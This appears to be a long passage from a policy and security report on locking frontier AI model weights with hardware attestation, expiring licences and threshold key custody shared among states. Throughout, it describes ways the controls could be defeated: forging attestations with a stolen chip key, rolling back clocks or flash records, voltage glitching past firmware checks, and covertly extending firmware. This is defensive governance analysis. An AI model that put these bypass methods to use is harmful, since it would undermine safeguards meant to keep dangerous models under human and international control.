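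Finally, the exchange assumes that no one has extracted the attestation keys from their chips. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and designs the chip never to reveal it to software. Even if that key is safe, an attacker who extracts the main processor's attestation key may be able to get *D*. He asks the broker for a challenge, writes a false statement containing the approved measurement and his own public key, and signs it with the stolen key. If the policy requires GPU evidence, he can have a genuine GPU sign the same challenge. The broker then finds valid certificates, a fresh challenge and an approved measurement, and encrypts *D* for the attacker. Revocation would stop him only after someone discovered the theft and reported the key. Until then, the broker's log would list his machine as an approved server.

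## Expiring licences and key renewal

Once the key broker has sent the data key *D* to an accelerator, it cannot take the key back. If the regulator later discovers that the data centre has broken its agreement, refusing new requests will not stop machines already running the model. A renewable licence lets each machine run the model only for a limited time, after which the machine must get a new licence or stop.

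According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the only reliable way for the regulator to switch off a chip remotely is to refuse to renew its licence. It points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop command. An owner who blocks messages also blocks licence renewals, so the chip stops sooner.

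### Renewing permission for one model

Suppose the custodian in the running example issues 24-hour licences for the lab's model. Renewal could work in four steps:

1. Along with *D*, the broker sends a signed licence that names the server and the model and sets an expiry time.
2. Software inside the TEE regularly compares the expiry time with a trusted clock.
3. Before the licence expires, the server sends fresh attestation evidence. The broker checks this against the current policy and revocation list, then signs a new licence.
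4. If no new licence arrives in time, the software stops the model and erases *D* and the decrypted weights.

The Weight Custody Manifest follows much the same plan. According to Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation, the model server must renew its permission at a configured interval or stop serving and wipe its key. The data centre cannot just delete this check, because altered software would have a different measurement and the broker would not send it *D*. The encrypted weights stay on disk, so a server that regains permission can load them again without another download.

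Stopping the server is easier than proving that it has erased everything. In his article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Siddique warns that a Python program can change its status to "lapsed" without clearing the key from memory. The decrypted weights must also be erased, since an accelerator that still holds them can run the model without *D*. After a lapse, the broker's log shows that the server stopped renewing, but this isn't evidence that it erased the key or the weights.

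Siddique leaves whoever deploys the system to find a suitable time source. An ordinary server clock would be unsuitable because the data centre's administrators could set it back every evening and keep a 24-hour licence valid indefinitely.

### Licensing a whole chip

A licence can also cover everything an accelerator does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set number of operations or memory transfers. When the chip has used these up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another licence. The main purpose is export control, because a stolen or smuggled chip would soon become useless. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues add an intermediate option where the chip needs a licence only for certain work, such as very large training runs.

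| Licence covers | What a lapse stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One model | That model, on servers that obey the licence | Other work on the same chips, and any unlocked copy of the model |
| One kind of work | New jobs of that kind | All other jobs |
| The whole chip | Everything on that chip | Work on chips outside the scheme |

Breaking a chip licence unlocks only one chip, so a state that wanted to train a large model would have to repeat the attack thousands of times. A model licence is more fragile, because a leak from a single accelerator is enough to let the model run without its licence.

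Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version of the chip licence called offline licensing, which doesn't require the chip to have a network connection. The chip's owner sends its identity number to the regulator, for example by email, and receives a small signed file to load onto it. The file contains the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

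When the chip starts, it checks that the licence file carries the chip's own number and the regulator's signature, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the new licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip's number prevents an owner from using one licence on more than one chip, and the rising licence number prevents him from using the same licence twice. The chip must also verify the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and reject earlier versions, so that owners can't load altered firmware or an older version without the meter. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's published description of the H100 that the chip already had these features, and estimated that a chipmaker could add offline licensing to existing chips within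 a year. He accepts that physical attacks could still defeat the licensing. Petrie and Aarne describe one that disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature, so that an unsigned version passes.

A chip must keep a record of the licences it has used, and that record is hard to protect. If it is in ordinary flash memory, an attacker can save a copy, use up a licence, and restore the old copy to use the licence again. On-chip fuses are safer because nobody can unblow them, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last 100 days with daily licences and almost 25 years with 90-day ones. In his basic design, the chip also loses its unused allowance whenever it powers off, so every restart would use up another fuse.

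Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number each time it starts and have the regulator sign it. The chip then needs no permanent record, but someone has to carry a message in each direction at every restart.

### Clocks and counters

A cycle counter is easy to build, since every AI chip already keeps track of its cycles. But it measures use, and a regulator usually wants a licence to expire by a set date. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save cycles for later. A licence for 90 days' worth of cycles would last 180 days on a chip that ran only half the time, and the chip's owner could choose when to use the remaining cycles. Stockpiling whole licences has the same effect. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after the chip has attested that it used the old ones.

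A licence timed by a secure real-time clock expires at a fixed time, whether or not the chip is used. But the clock has to keep running while the machine is off, so it needs its own power supply, and the enclosure has to protect both. If the clock loses power, the chip has no reliable measure of how much time has passed. The safe response is to require a new licence, even though an honest owner with a flat battery then has to wait for one.

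Attackers may also interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signal. As a defence, Petrie proposes comparing several of the chip's clocks and discarding the remaining allowance if their readings differ. This makes tampering harder, but a false alarm would stop a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

### FlexHEG's expiring firmware

FlexHEG attaches the expiry date to its firmware. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each update would specify its own lifetime, and an onboard clock would track it. The first versions might last only a month so that states could fix bugs quickly. Later ones might last three months, or less if AI development became fast enough to require frequent rule changes.

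Petrie and Aarne describe a variant with separate licences, each specifying the oldest firmware version the chip may run. The chip stops if it has gone too long without a licence or if its firmware is too old. Regulators could then renew permission without writing new firmware each time.

Voluntary updates would leave two ways to cheat. If chips could return to earlier firmware, an owner could install the new rules, attest to them, and then switch back. Even if chips could only move forward, a state could quietly delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, and meanwhile it alone could do what the new rules prohibited. Expiry limits this delay to the lifetime of the old version.

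A flexHEG chip could keep working in a limited way after its licence expires. Petrie and colleagues' 2024 interim report suggests that it could revert to a permanently approved minimal set of rules, which might restrict only the size of the cluster. The 2025 series adds that the chip could also keep running particular jobs that authorities had permanently approved, such as answering requests with a model known to be safe. In Siddique's description, the Weight Custody Manifest has no such fallback, and the model stops when permission lapses.

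Petrie and Aarne note that if someone finds a flaw in a permanent fallback, nobody can fix it on a chip without the owner's cooperation. Approving a model forever is also risky, because people may discover a dangerous use for it years later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that fallback rules will be very hard to build into early devices, so the first generation might have to lock down when their licences expire.

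### Choosing the interval

Short licences let a regulator stop the model quickly, but they leave honest operators more exposed to failures in the renewal service. If each licence lasts for a time *L* and the machine renews it only when it expires, a regulator who decides at a random moment to refuse the next renewal will wait *L*/2 on average, and *L* at most, for the machine to stop. The average wait is 12 hours with 24-hour licences and 45 days with 90-day licences.

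A machine cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal, since no new licence arrives in either case. If an honest operator's licence expired just after the renewal service failed, the machine would stop almost immediately. Operators can avoid this by renewing early. A machine that gets a fresh licence of length *L* after every shorter period *g* can survive any outage of up to *L* − *g*. After a refusal, it runs for *L* − *g*/2 on average.

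| Licence length | How often the machine renews | Average use after refusal | Longest use after refusal | Outage it can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | At expiry | 12 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23.5 hours | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 90 days | At expiry | 45 days | 90 days | None |
| 90 days | Every day | 89.5 days | 90 days | 89 days |

Early renewal therefore gives a dishonest operator nearly as much extra time as an honest one. A regulator should plan for the longest time, not the average, because a state that intends to break the rules can renew just before it starts. Frontier training runs take weeks or months, so under 90-day licences the state might finish one before its chips stopped. Under 24-hour licences, it would have to hide what it was doing from the regulator at every renewal.

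A large data centre might shut down gradually if its licences were not renewed. If 9,000 chips had 90-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, a refusal to renew would disable 100 chips a day. The operator could keep a model running for most of the 90 days by moving it to the chips with the most time left. Giving every chip the same expiry date would prevent this, but would also make any failure on that date far more disruptive.

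The interval also affects how the regulator protects its signing key. Officials could sign 90-day licences at a quarterly ceremony, like the one for the internet's root key, and keep their own key offline between ceremonies. Daily licences would practically require an automated service with the key always available. Anyone who stole that key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign, which would mean running several such services.

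Frequent renewal is especially awkward for machines with no network connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction, so that licences can enter a site without weights leaving by the same route. This would work for Petrie's signed files, but the Weight Custody Manifest would need more than a diode because its servers have to send evidence out before they can renew.

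The right renewal interval depends partly on the harm that a sudden stop would cause. In a presentation on medical scanners, DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, recommends that machines repeat their attestation regularly but switch to a safe reduced mode if it fails, instead of shutting down with a patient inside. A data centre could finish the requests in progress and refuse new ones. For a single leased model, a licence of a few days seems a reasonable compromise, since it would outlast most outages and a lapse would stop only one service. A licence for the whole chip would need to last longer, because a failed renewal could also stop a hospital's or a bank's computing.

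### Refusing renewal to enforce a treaty

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its Compute Pause Button, a proposed global system for halting training runs above a set amount of computation. A treaty body would stop issuing licences, and the chips' existing licences would expire without anyone having to enter the data centre. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not yet ready for deployment.

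This can stop a particular model only if its weights have never left compliant hardware. If the lab in the running example saved a plaintext copy before encrypting the model, refusing to renew the model's licence has no effect on that copy. A chip licence would keep the lab from running the copy on licensed accelerators, so it would need other accelerators. A secret copy of the data key *D* would be just as useful to the lab, because renewing a licence doesn't change *D*. Even if the model were re-encrypted under a new data key every month, *D* would still decrypt the old files.

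The clock and the firmware also have to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who may have a government's help when the licences enforce a treaty. Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key in firmware signed by the chipmaker. The chipmaker could sign another version that skips the licence check, and its home government might order it to do so for that country's own chips. A rival state that bought the same chips would still need licences to run them. FlexHEG reduces this danger by requiring several parties to sign each update.

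Refusing to renew a licence is most effective against a foreign customer who received only encrypted weights and cannot break the hardware, because that customer loses the model when the licence lapses. It may achieve nothing against a state whose own lab trained the model outside protected hardware. The states with the most advanced AI are in this second position, which limits how far a treaty can rely on non-renewal.

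### The danger of coercion

This imbalance strengthens the main political objection to expiring licences, which is that whoever renews them can threaten to cut a country off, perhaps over a trade dispute unrelated to AI. The more a country's companies and public services depend on licensed chips, the more it would have to concede.

A regulator can refuse an individual licence to one country. FlexHEG's common rules offer some protection against this, because expired firmware would disable everyone's chips together. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update and shut down only its rivals' chips.

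Fallback rules would reduce the damage from a lost licence by letting a country keep running small clusters and permanently approved models, which could maintain many ordinary services. The country would still lose the ability to develop frontier models, and major states would probably find a lasting loss unacceptable. The rules also have to specify which locked models remain available. Putting the lab's trillion-parameter model on the permanent list would remove the threat of a cutoff, but it would also mean that nobody could ever stop that model by refusing renewal.

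Another reply is to let the current firmware continue during a dispute. Under the flexHEG proposal, some of the states that approve updates could sign an extension, so one holdout could not shut everything down. The number of signatures required would affect how the states share control. A fully automatic extension would go too far, because permission would then continue until the states agreed on a change instead of expiring on its own.

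A state could also abuse extensions in secret. It might approve stricter rules along with every other state, but also sign an extension of the old firmware and use it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules exist. Inspectors could require all chips to attest to their firmware version, but the state might claim that some chips were lost in transit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not produce conflicting updates, though the paper leaves the details to further research.

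States could also agree in advance on the grounds for refusing a licence. For example, they could limit refusals to genuine threats to international security and write that limit into national law. A chip cannot enforce such a promise, because it cannot detect why a licence failed to arrive. The limit would also be hard to program into the firmware, since nobody has a precise technical definition of a rule that unfairly disadvantages one country. Courts or arbitrators would have to decide whether a refusal was allowed, and chips with 24-hour licences might stop working long before the ruling.

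A country worried about being cut off could instead ask for a year's licences in advance. That would give it time to negotiate or find other hardware, but the treaty body would lose the power to stop it during that year.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also describe binding commitments, in which the owner commits its chips to certain rules for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early. Other states can verify the commitment. When the period ends, the restrictions lapse and the chips keep working, the reverse of what happens when a licence expires. Nobody can therefore use these commitments to switch off another country's computers, or to stop a country from leaving at expiry. But if states promise to renew well before their commitments expire, a missed renewal gives the others some warning.

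## Sharing control of keys among states

A government that controls a key alone can cut off everyone else's access, so rival states are unlikely to accept that arrangement. A treaty could instead divide control. For example, it could allow the lab's trillion-parameter model to run only for agreed purposes and have five custodians share control of the wrapping key *K*. Releasing the data key *D* would then require approval from at least three of them. This is called threshold control, or *k* of *n*, where *k* is 3 and *n* is 5.

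### Splitting a key into pieces

Ordinary locks are poorly suited to sharing control. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution uses a curve. It takes three points to determine a parabola, so the secret can be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian gets one other point on it. As a toy example, let *K* be 6. The formula adds two random numbers, 4 and 3, and keeps only the remainder after division by 17:

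*q*(*x*) = 6 + 4*x* + 3*x*²

The five pieces are *q*(1) = 13, *q*(2) = 9, *q*(3) = 11, *q*(4) = 2 and *q*(5) = 16. The first three custodians can recover the key:

*K* = 3*q*(1) − 3*q*(2) + *q*(3) = 39 − 27 + 11 = 23, which leaves 6 after division by 17.

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Two custodians who combine their pieces learn nothing about *K*, because for each of its 17 possible values, exactly one parabola passes through that value and their two points. A real 256-bit key needs a much larger prime than 17, but each piece is only about as long as the key.

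The custodians can also replace their pieces without changing *K*, by drawing a new parabola from the same starting value. Old and new pieces don't work together, so a spy who stole one piece before the change and two after it still couldn't rebuild the key.

The scheme is vulnerable when the key is rebuilt for use. Shamir imagines a company whose cheque-signing device accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs, and destroys the key. If rival states used such a device for *K*, whoever had tampered with it could copy *K* and would no longer need the others. Whoever chose the original parabola would also know *K*.

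### Using a key without rebuilding it

Threshold cryptography avoids both problems. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes it as a distributed computation that carries out a cryptographic algorithm without combining the secret key in any one place.

Suppose *K* is a private key, and the lab wraps *D* with the matching public key using ElGamal, a standard encryption method. The wrapped key then includes a number *R*, and unwrapping it requires *R* to the power of *K*. Each custodian raises *R* to the power of its own piece and sends back the result. The first three results combine as follows:

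(*R*¹³)³ × (*R*⁹)⁻³ × *R*¹¹ = *R*²³ = *R*⁶

The last step works because the exponents also wrap around at 17. The answer is *R* to the power of *K*, although nobody has calculated *K*. It unwraps only this data key.

The custodians can create *K* the same way. Each picks a secret number, splits it among all five, and adds up the pieces it receives. The totals are pieces of a new key that no party has ever known.

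This suits states that distrust one another, because each can keep its piece in an HSM that it chose and inspected. Each state can also check the accelerator's attestation itself before answering, and encrypt its answer so that only the attested TEE can read it. The TEE combines the three answers, and no broker handles *D*. An intruder would have to deceive three states instead of one. But if all five states rely on the same chipmaker's certificates, an intruder with one stolen attestation key could deceive them all.

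Brandão and Peralta require the key to stay secret even when some parties break the protocol, but they accept designs in which those parties can make the operation fail. A state could therefore block a release by sending faulty answers while claiming to cooperate, unless the scheme identifies who cheated.

The technology is still some way from being standardised. By October 2026, NIST had collected 60 preview proposals, including threshold versions of AES and of decryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum resistance matters for long-lived models because a large quantum computer could break ElGamal and unwrap an old copy of *D*. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for full submissions only after that month's talks.

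### Why the data key still reaches the accelerator

Threshold cryptography protects *K*, but *D* must still be sent to the accelerator. Anyone who copied *D* there could unlock the model, even if the custodians later voted to refuse access. When custodians approve a request, they are therefore trusting the security of the particular machines that will receive *D*.

States could avoid this by sharing the model itself. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) describe computing on weights that remain split among several parties, but they say encrypted deep learning is about a hundred times slower. A faster option is model splitting, in which each party holds different weights in readable form. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an internationally monitored data centre could perform a small but crucial part of the computation, such as one layer, while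 a country's own data centres did the rest.

A country with 59 layers of a 60-layer model could not run it without the monitored layer, but it might train a replacement, since it would already have most of what it needed. How much the replacement would cost is an open research question, and Reuel and colleagues found little work on model splitting as a way to share control.

### What 3 of 5 provides

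With a 3-of-5 key, any three custodians can unlock the model by colluding or keep it locked by refusing. The key survives the loss of any two pieces. The table compares this with other thresholds, assuming that each custodian is available 95 percent of the time, that a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing any one piece, and that all of these events are independent.

| Pieces needed | Refusals that block | Losses the key survives | Time the key is usable | Chance that the thief gets enough pieces |
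|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 4 | Over 99.99% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 3 | Over 99.99% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 77.4% | 0.00003% |

The key would be unusable for about ten hours a year if three of the five states had to agree to its use, and for nearly 83 days if all five did.

The assumption of independence could easily fail. Three allied custodians might all withdraw on the same day for political reasons, and a flaw in one model of HSM could expose every piece stored in it. The figures are a fair guide to accidents, but they don't predict how states would behave in a dispute.

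### Who could hold the pieces

The developer's government is the easiest custodian to set up because it already has legal authority over the lab and usually has a capable security service. It is also the party that other states most want to restrain. It could reasonably hold one piece of the key, but if it held the whole key, other states would have to trust it to comply with the treaty.

A neutral state has less reason to cheat, though a stronger one can pressure or infiltrate it. Crypto AG was based in neutral Switzerland.

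An international body could employ its own technical staff and apply the same procedures to every country. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, notes that treaty members can build shared institutions that no country could create alone, such as common certification authorities. But the body's employees would still be citizens of particular countries, and the safe holding its keys would be in one of those countries.

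Rival blocs could each hold pieces of the key, so that neither had to trust the other's custodian. Suppose two blocs hold two pieces each and an international body holds the fifth. If unlocking the model takes three pieces, one bloc and the body could do it over the other bloc's objection. If it takes four, either bloc could block a release, and the two blocs together could proceed without the body.

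Two blocs could also split *K* into two halves, both needed to use the key, and divide each half among three custodians within one bloc, any two of whom could reconstruct it. Each bloc would have a veto but could still supply its half if it lost one custodian. If each custodian were available 95 percent of the time, the key would be usable 98.6 percent of the time. This seems the most realistic arrangement for rivals with roughly equal power.

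### Published proposals

Few people have published proposals for multinational custody of model weights. The most explicit is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note. It describes a project in which several democracies would jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would, if this is technically feasible, encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to nine founding members, and decryption would require two thirds of them to agree. Leaders of all nine would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the United States, which would host half the computing power, from taking over the project.

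With nine members, the rule would let any six decrypt the weights. Five of the nine are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence closely and would need only one more partner. The key rule also conflicts with the voting rule. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so no major decision could reach the required two thirds without it, yet six other members could decrypt the weights against its wishes. The note doesn't specify a cryptographic scheme.

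The project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat in more detail.

Other proposals are vaguer about keys. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a shared international computing cluster that could securely transfer trained weights to licensed organisations in each member state. It compares this to President Eisenhower's idea of an international "nuclear bank" that would hold fissile material. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware-enforced custody could help states make verifiable commitments about who can use a model.

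### Joint control in flexHEG

Under FlexHEG, approvers would share control over the chip's rules instead of over decryption. Each approver would sign a firmware update with its own key, and the chip would check the signatures against public keys installed when the device was assembled. Signing authority is easier to share safely than a decryption key because no approver's secret has to enter the chip. The signatures also show who approved the update.

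In the basic configuration in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, every approver must sign. The approvers would be a small group of major states or blocs, and smaller states might share one seat. Requiring consensus makes it hard for any group to use the rules for its own political ends. But a new safety rule could pass only if even the approver least worried about the risk agreed, and each additional approver would slow agreement.

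The alternative is a supermajority, perhaps with more votes for some states than others. This prevents a single state from blocking a necessary rule, but the majority could also target that state, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state. Major states would therefore want enough votes to block changes on their own. If a change requires *k* of *n* votes, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1, not *n* − *k* as the paper states. With 3 of 5, for example, two refusals still leave three willing signers.

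States must also choose how many signatures are needed to extend the current firmware during a dispute. If one signature is enough, a state can secretly extend the old rules for itself. If there are three approvers and two must sign, any two can threaten to shut down the third.

States also have to trust the device that counts the signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests passing every message through two secure processors, one made by each bloc to the same specification. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A hidden flaw in one processor could then do little unless the other had a matching flaw. Countries outside the blocs could trust the device too, as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding. The processors would need a casing that both sides trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. In the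 paper's illustration, the duplication raises the cost of security from 5 percent of the device's cost to 10 percent.

Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. This wouldn't work for the secure processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips.

Control over a model may not satisfy a state that fears what its rivals will do with their lead, so the paper considers two further guarantees. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a leading state would commit not to use AI in ways that threaten other states' security, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Verifying this could require monitoring a country's entire research system. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, states would be kept from getting too far ahead, perhaps by having to share their best models. Leading states would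 much prefer the first guarantee, and lagging states the second.

Locked weights would help most with sharing models. The leader could encrypt a model for other states' flexHEG devices, so that those states could run it privately but not extract the weights or remove its safeguards. The leader could also make the transfer irrevocable.

### Seizure, spying and legal orders

A country that hosts a custodian could seize its HSM but would get only one piece. The other custodians could then issue new pieces and leave the seized one out. The country hosting the data centre is more dangerous, because its soldiers could take accelerators with *D* and the plaintext weights already inside. Kill switches and short licences help only if the chips erase their secrets before anyone can extract them.

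Spies would have five targets instead of one, some of them probably poorly defended, but they would still need to steal three pieces. Brandão and Peralta ask designers to plan for attackers who compromise custodians one after another. If the custodians replaced their pieces every month, such an attacker would have only a month to steal three. This works only if custodians destroy their old pieces, which the others cannot easily verify. Using HSMs from different suppliers would reduce the risk of one flaw exposing several pieces.

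A court or security agency could order a custodian to use its piece of the key, possibly in secret. One order accomplishes little if three of the five pieces are needed, but three allied governments could issue matching orders. A treaty can give an international body legal immunity, though that doesn't protect its staff's relatives at home. National law also limits what the body can do directly. *Beyond Training* points out that even under an international agreement, each country would enforce licensing and off-switches against its own providers. The body might refuse to release a key, but it would normally need the lab's government to enforce any orders it gave the lab.

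### Deadlock and dependence

Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. If a treaty exists to stop dangerous uses of a model, a deadlock that leaves the model locked may be acceptable, though much less so if hospitals already rely on it.

Different decisions can have different thresholds, such as three signatures to restart an approved service and five to change its software, but the threshold for releasing *D* matters most. If three custodians can send *D* to a machine of their choice, they can ignore a rule that requires five signatures for anything else. The higher threshold is reliable only if each custodian's HSM rejects requests from unapproved machines, and the custodians may be able to alter their own HSMs.

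States may also refuse to let others switch off a system they depend on. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, advises countries to prepare for losing access to foreign models by keeping lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them. Encrypted weights whose key is held by three foreign governments would be a poor fallback by that standard, because those governments could withhold the key.

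The FlexHEG proposal partly addresses this concern by having chips accept an operating licence signed by any one of several major states. A country's chips would stop working only if all of those states refused to sign. One friendly state could therefore keep the chips running, even if the country was breaking the treaty. An irrevocable transfer of the model would protect the country more fully, but it has the same drawback because nobody could stop the model's use later. States might more readily accept joint control of a few of the most capable models if they had weaker models of their own for essential services.

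### When one party already has the plaintext

Joint control covers only the ciphertext that a party has declared and the keys that decrypt it. If the lab in the running example had kept a plaintext copy or *D* itself, it could run the model even if all five custodians refused.

If the lab kept a hidden copy, its government would also gain more from a veto. That government could vote against every release, citing safety, and deny the model to its rivals while the lab kept using it in secret. Requiring unanimous consent would make this worse, because one refusal would be enough to block a release.

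To avoid this, the custodians would have to create the wrapping key together before training began, and the lab would have to do all the training inside protected hardware that generated *D* itself. If the model already exists, the custodians can control future releases to other countries, but they have to trust the owner's claim that it kept no copy.

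## Accelerators that do not take part

A stolen or hidden plaintext copy is useful only to someone who has chips that will run it. The regime described so far covers participating accelerators, which can attest and enforce its rules. Other accelerators do not weaken the encryption. If the data centre in the running example bought a thousand of them and copied the ciphertext *C* to every disk, it still could not run the model, because the key broker would not send those machines the data key *D*.

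Non-participating chips can run any plaintext copy of a model's weights, whether a thief took it or the lab kept it. They can also train new models that nobody locks. Key custody already cannot control Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, because anyone can download its weights and there is no key to track.

### Which chips can attest in late 2026

In early 2026, Jang found on-chip protection only at Nvidia. Nvidia still has the most mature products, but Google has since announced a rival.

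Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 can perform attestation and isolate their memory. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional card that Google Cloud offers in confidential virtual machines, can do both too. Only one component of Nvidia's system, the GPU's kernel module, is open source. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports experiments on the system but has to speculate about some of the parts the researchers could not reach.

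Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, announced Google's TPU 8tx on 9 November. Gibson (2026), in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. It depends on an AMD main processor. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, that processor's security system checks each TPU's identity and settings before giving it access to protected memory. The weights stay encrypted in the server's memory and in transit, and hardware isolates them while the TPU is computing.

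Google has not published key security details, and TechRadar found that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed the 8tx as "coming soon" and recommended it for confidential inference and small-scale training. Google sells a different system, the TPU 8t, for training frontier models.

Google already uses attestation on TPUs in its own service, Private AI Compute. Google says the service's trusted machines run only attested workloads and that administrators cannot access the machines. A regulator would need a way to verify the attestations independently of Google before relying on these claims.

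AMD's position is less clear. For its MI400 accelerators, AMD (2026) advertises secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protections", but does not mention attestation or a TEE. According to Jang, AMD's accelerators can connect to a TEE on the main processor but have none of their own. The MI400 may have more protection than its launch announcement describes, but a regulator would need to see evidence of it.

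According to Jang, Amazon's servers can attest that they are running trusted software before they decrypt a model's weights, but its Trainium accelerators had no trusted execution environment (TEE) in early 2026.

Huawei's Ascend 910A, the chip used in the GuardAIn experiment, can gain attestation and memory protection without new silicon. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) added both by modifying the chip's firmware, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost only 0.028 percent of its speed. This was a research prototype, so it does not show that the chips Huawei sells can provide either feature. A regulator should treat Huawei's chips, and other Chinese accelerators such as Cambricon's, as non-participating until their makers provide attestations that other states can check.

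| Accelerator | Support for attestation and protected weights | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre chips since the H100 | In commercial use | Proprietary firmware; owners can leave the protection off |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced in November 2026, not yet generally available | Depends on AMD's processor; key details unpublished |
| AMD MI400 series | Secure boot and encrypted links | No attestation in the launch announcement |
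| Amazon Trainium | Attestation of the server, as of early 2026 | No TEE on the accelerator |
| Huawei Ascend | Research prototype on the 910A | No evidence of a commercial version |
| Nvidia chips before the H100 | None | Too old for Nvidia's GPU protection |

Even the chips in the first row take part only partly. They can attest, but their owner can turn off confidential mode and load any unencrypted model. Nvidia designed the feature to protect its customers' secrets and had no reason to make the chip block unencrypted weights. Unless chipmakers add such a restriction, nearly every AI accelerator now in use could run an escaped copy of the lab's model.

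### Serving one model on mixed hardware

Large labs usually use several kinds of chip. Jang notes that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom to add to its Nvidia fleet. Each kind of chip may need the weights in a slightly different format, but a thief who steals any version gets essentially the same model.

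Suppose the lab in the running example serves its model on 9,000 protected chips and 1,000 unprotected ones. A spy agency has a 1 percent chance of extracting the weights from the protected group and a 20 percent chance with the other. If the two attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (0.99 × 0.80) = 20.8%.

Even if the lab made the protected group completely secure, the figure would fall only to 20 percent. The security of the fleet therefore depends largely on its least protected chips, though they are only a tenth of it.

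The safest solution is to run the most sensitive model only on protected chips and use the unprotected ones for weaker models. Jang warns that this gets harder as a lab's hardware becomes more varied. A lab short of computing power would also be tempted to make exceptions. Another option is to attach the unprotected accelerators to a TEE on the main processor, the fallback that Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not consider fully secure.

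If the key broker's policy requires evidence from the accelerator, it will refuse all 1,000 unprotected chips. The custodian could make an exception and record those machines in the ledger, but the regulator would then have no hardware evidence of what they did with the weights. Giving each group its own data key would not solve this, because a plaintext copy from one group can be used without a key.

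### How many chips it takes to run a model

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the accelerators' combined memory. The minimum number of chips is therefore the size of the weights divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. The table gives this minimum for the one-terabyte model in the running example and for Kimi K3, using its download size of 1.56 terabytes. AMD lists 432 gigabytes of memory for its MI455X, and xpu.pub (2026) lists 288 gigabytes for Nvidia's Rubin.

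| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips for 1 TB | Chips for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 3 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 4 | 6 |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | 5 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 20 |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | 32 GB | 32 | 49 |

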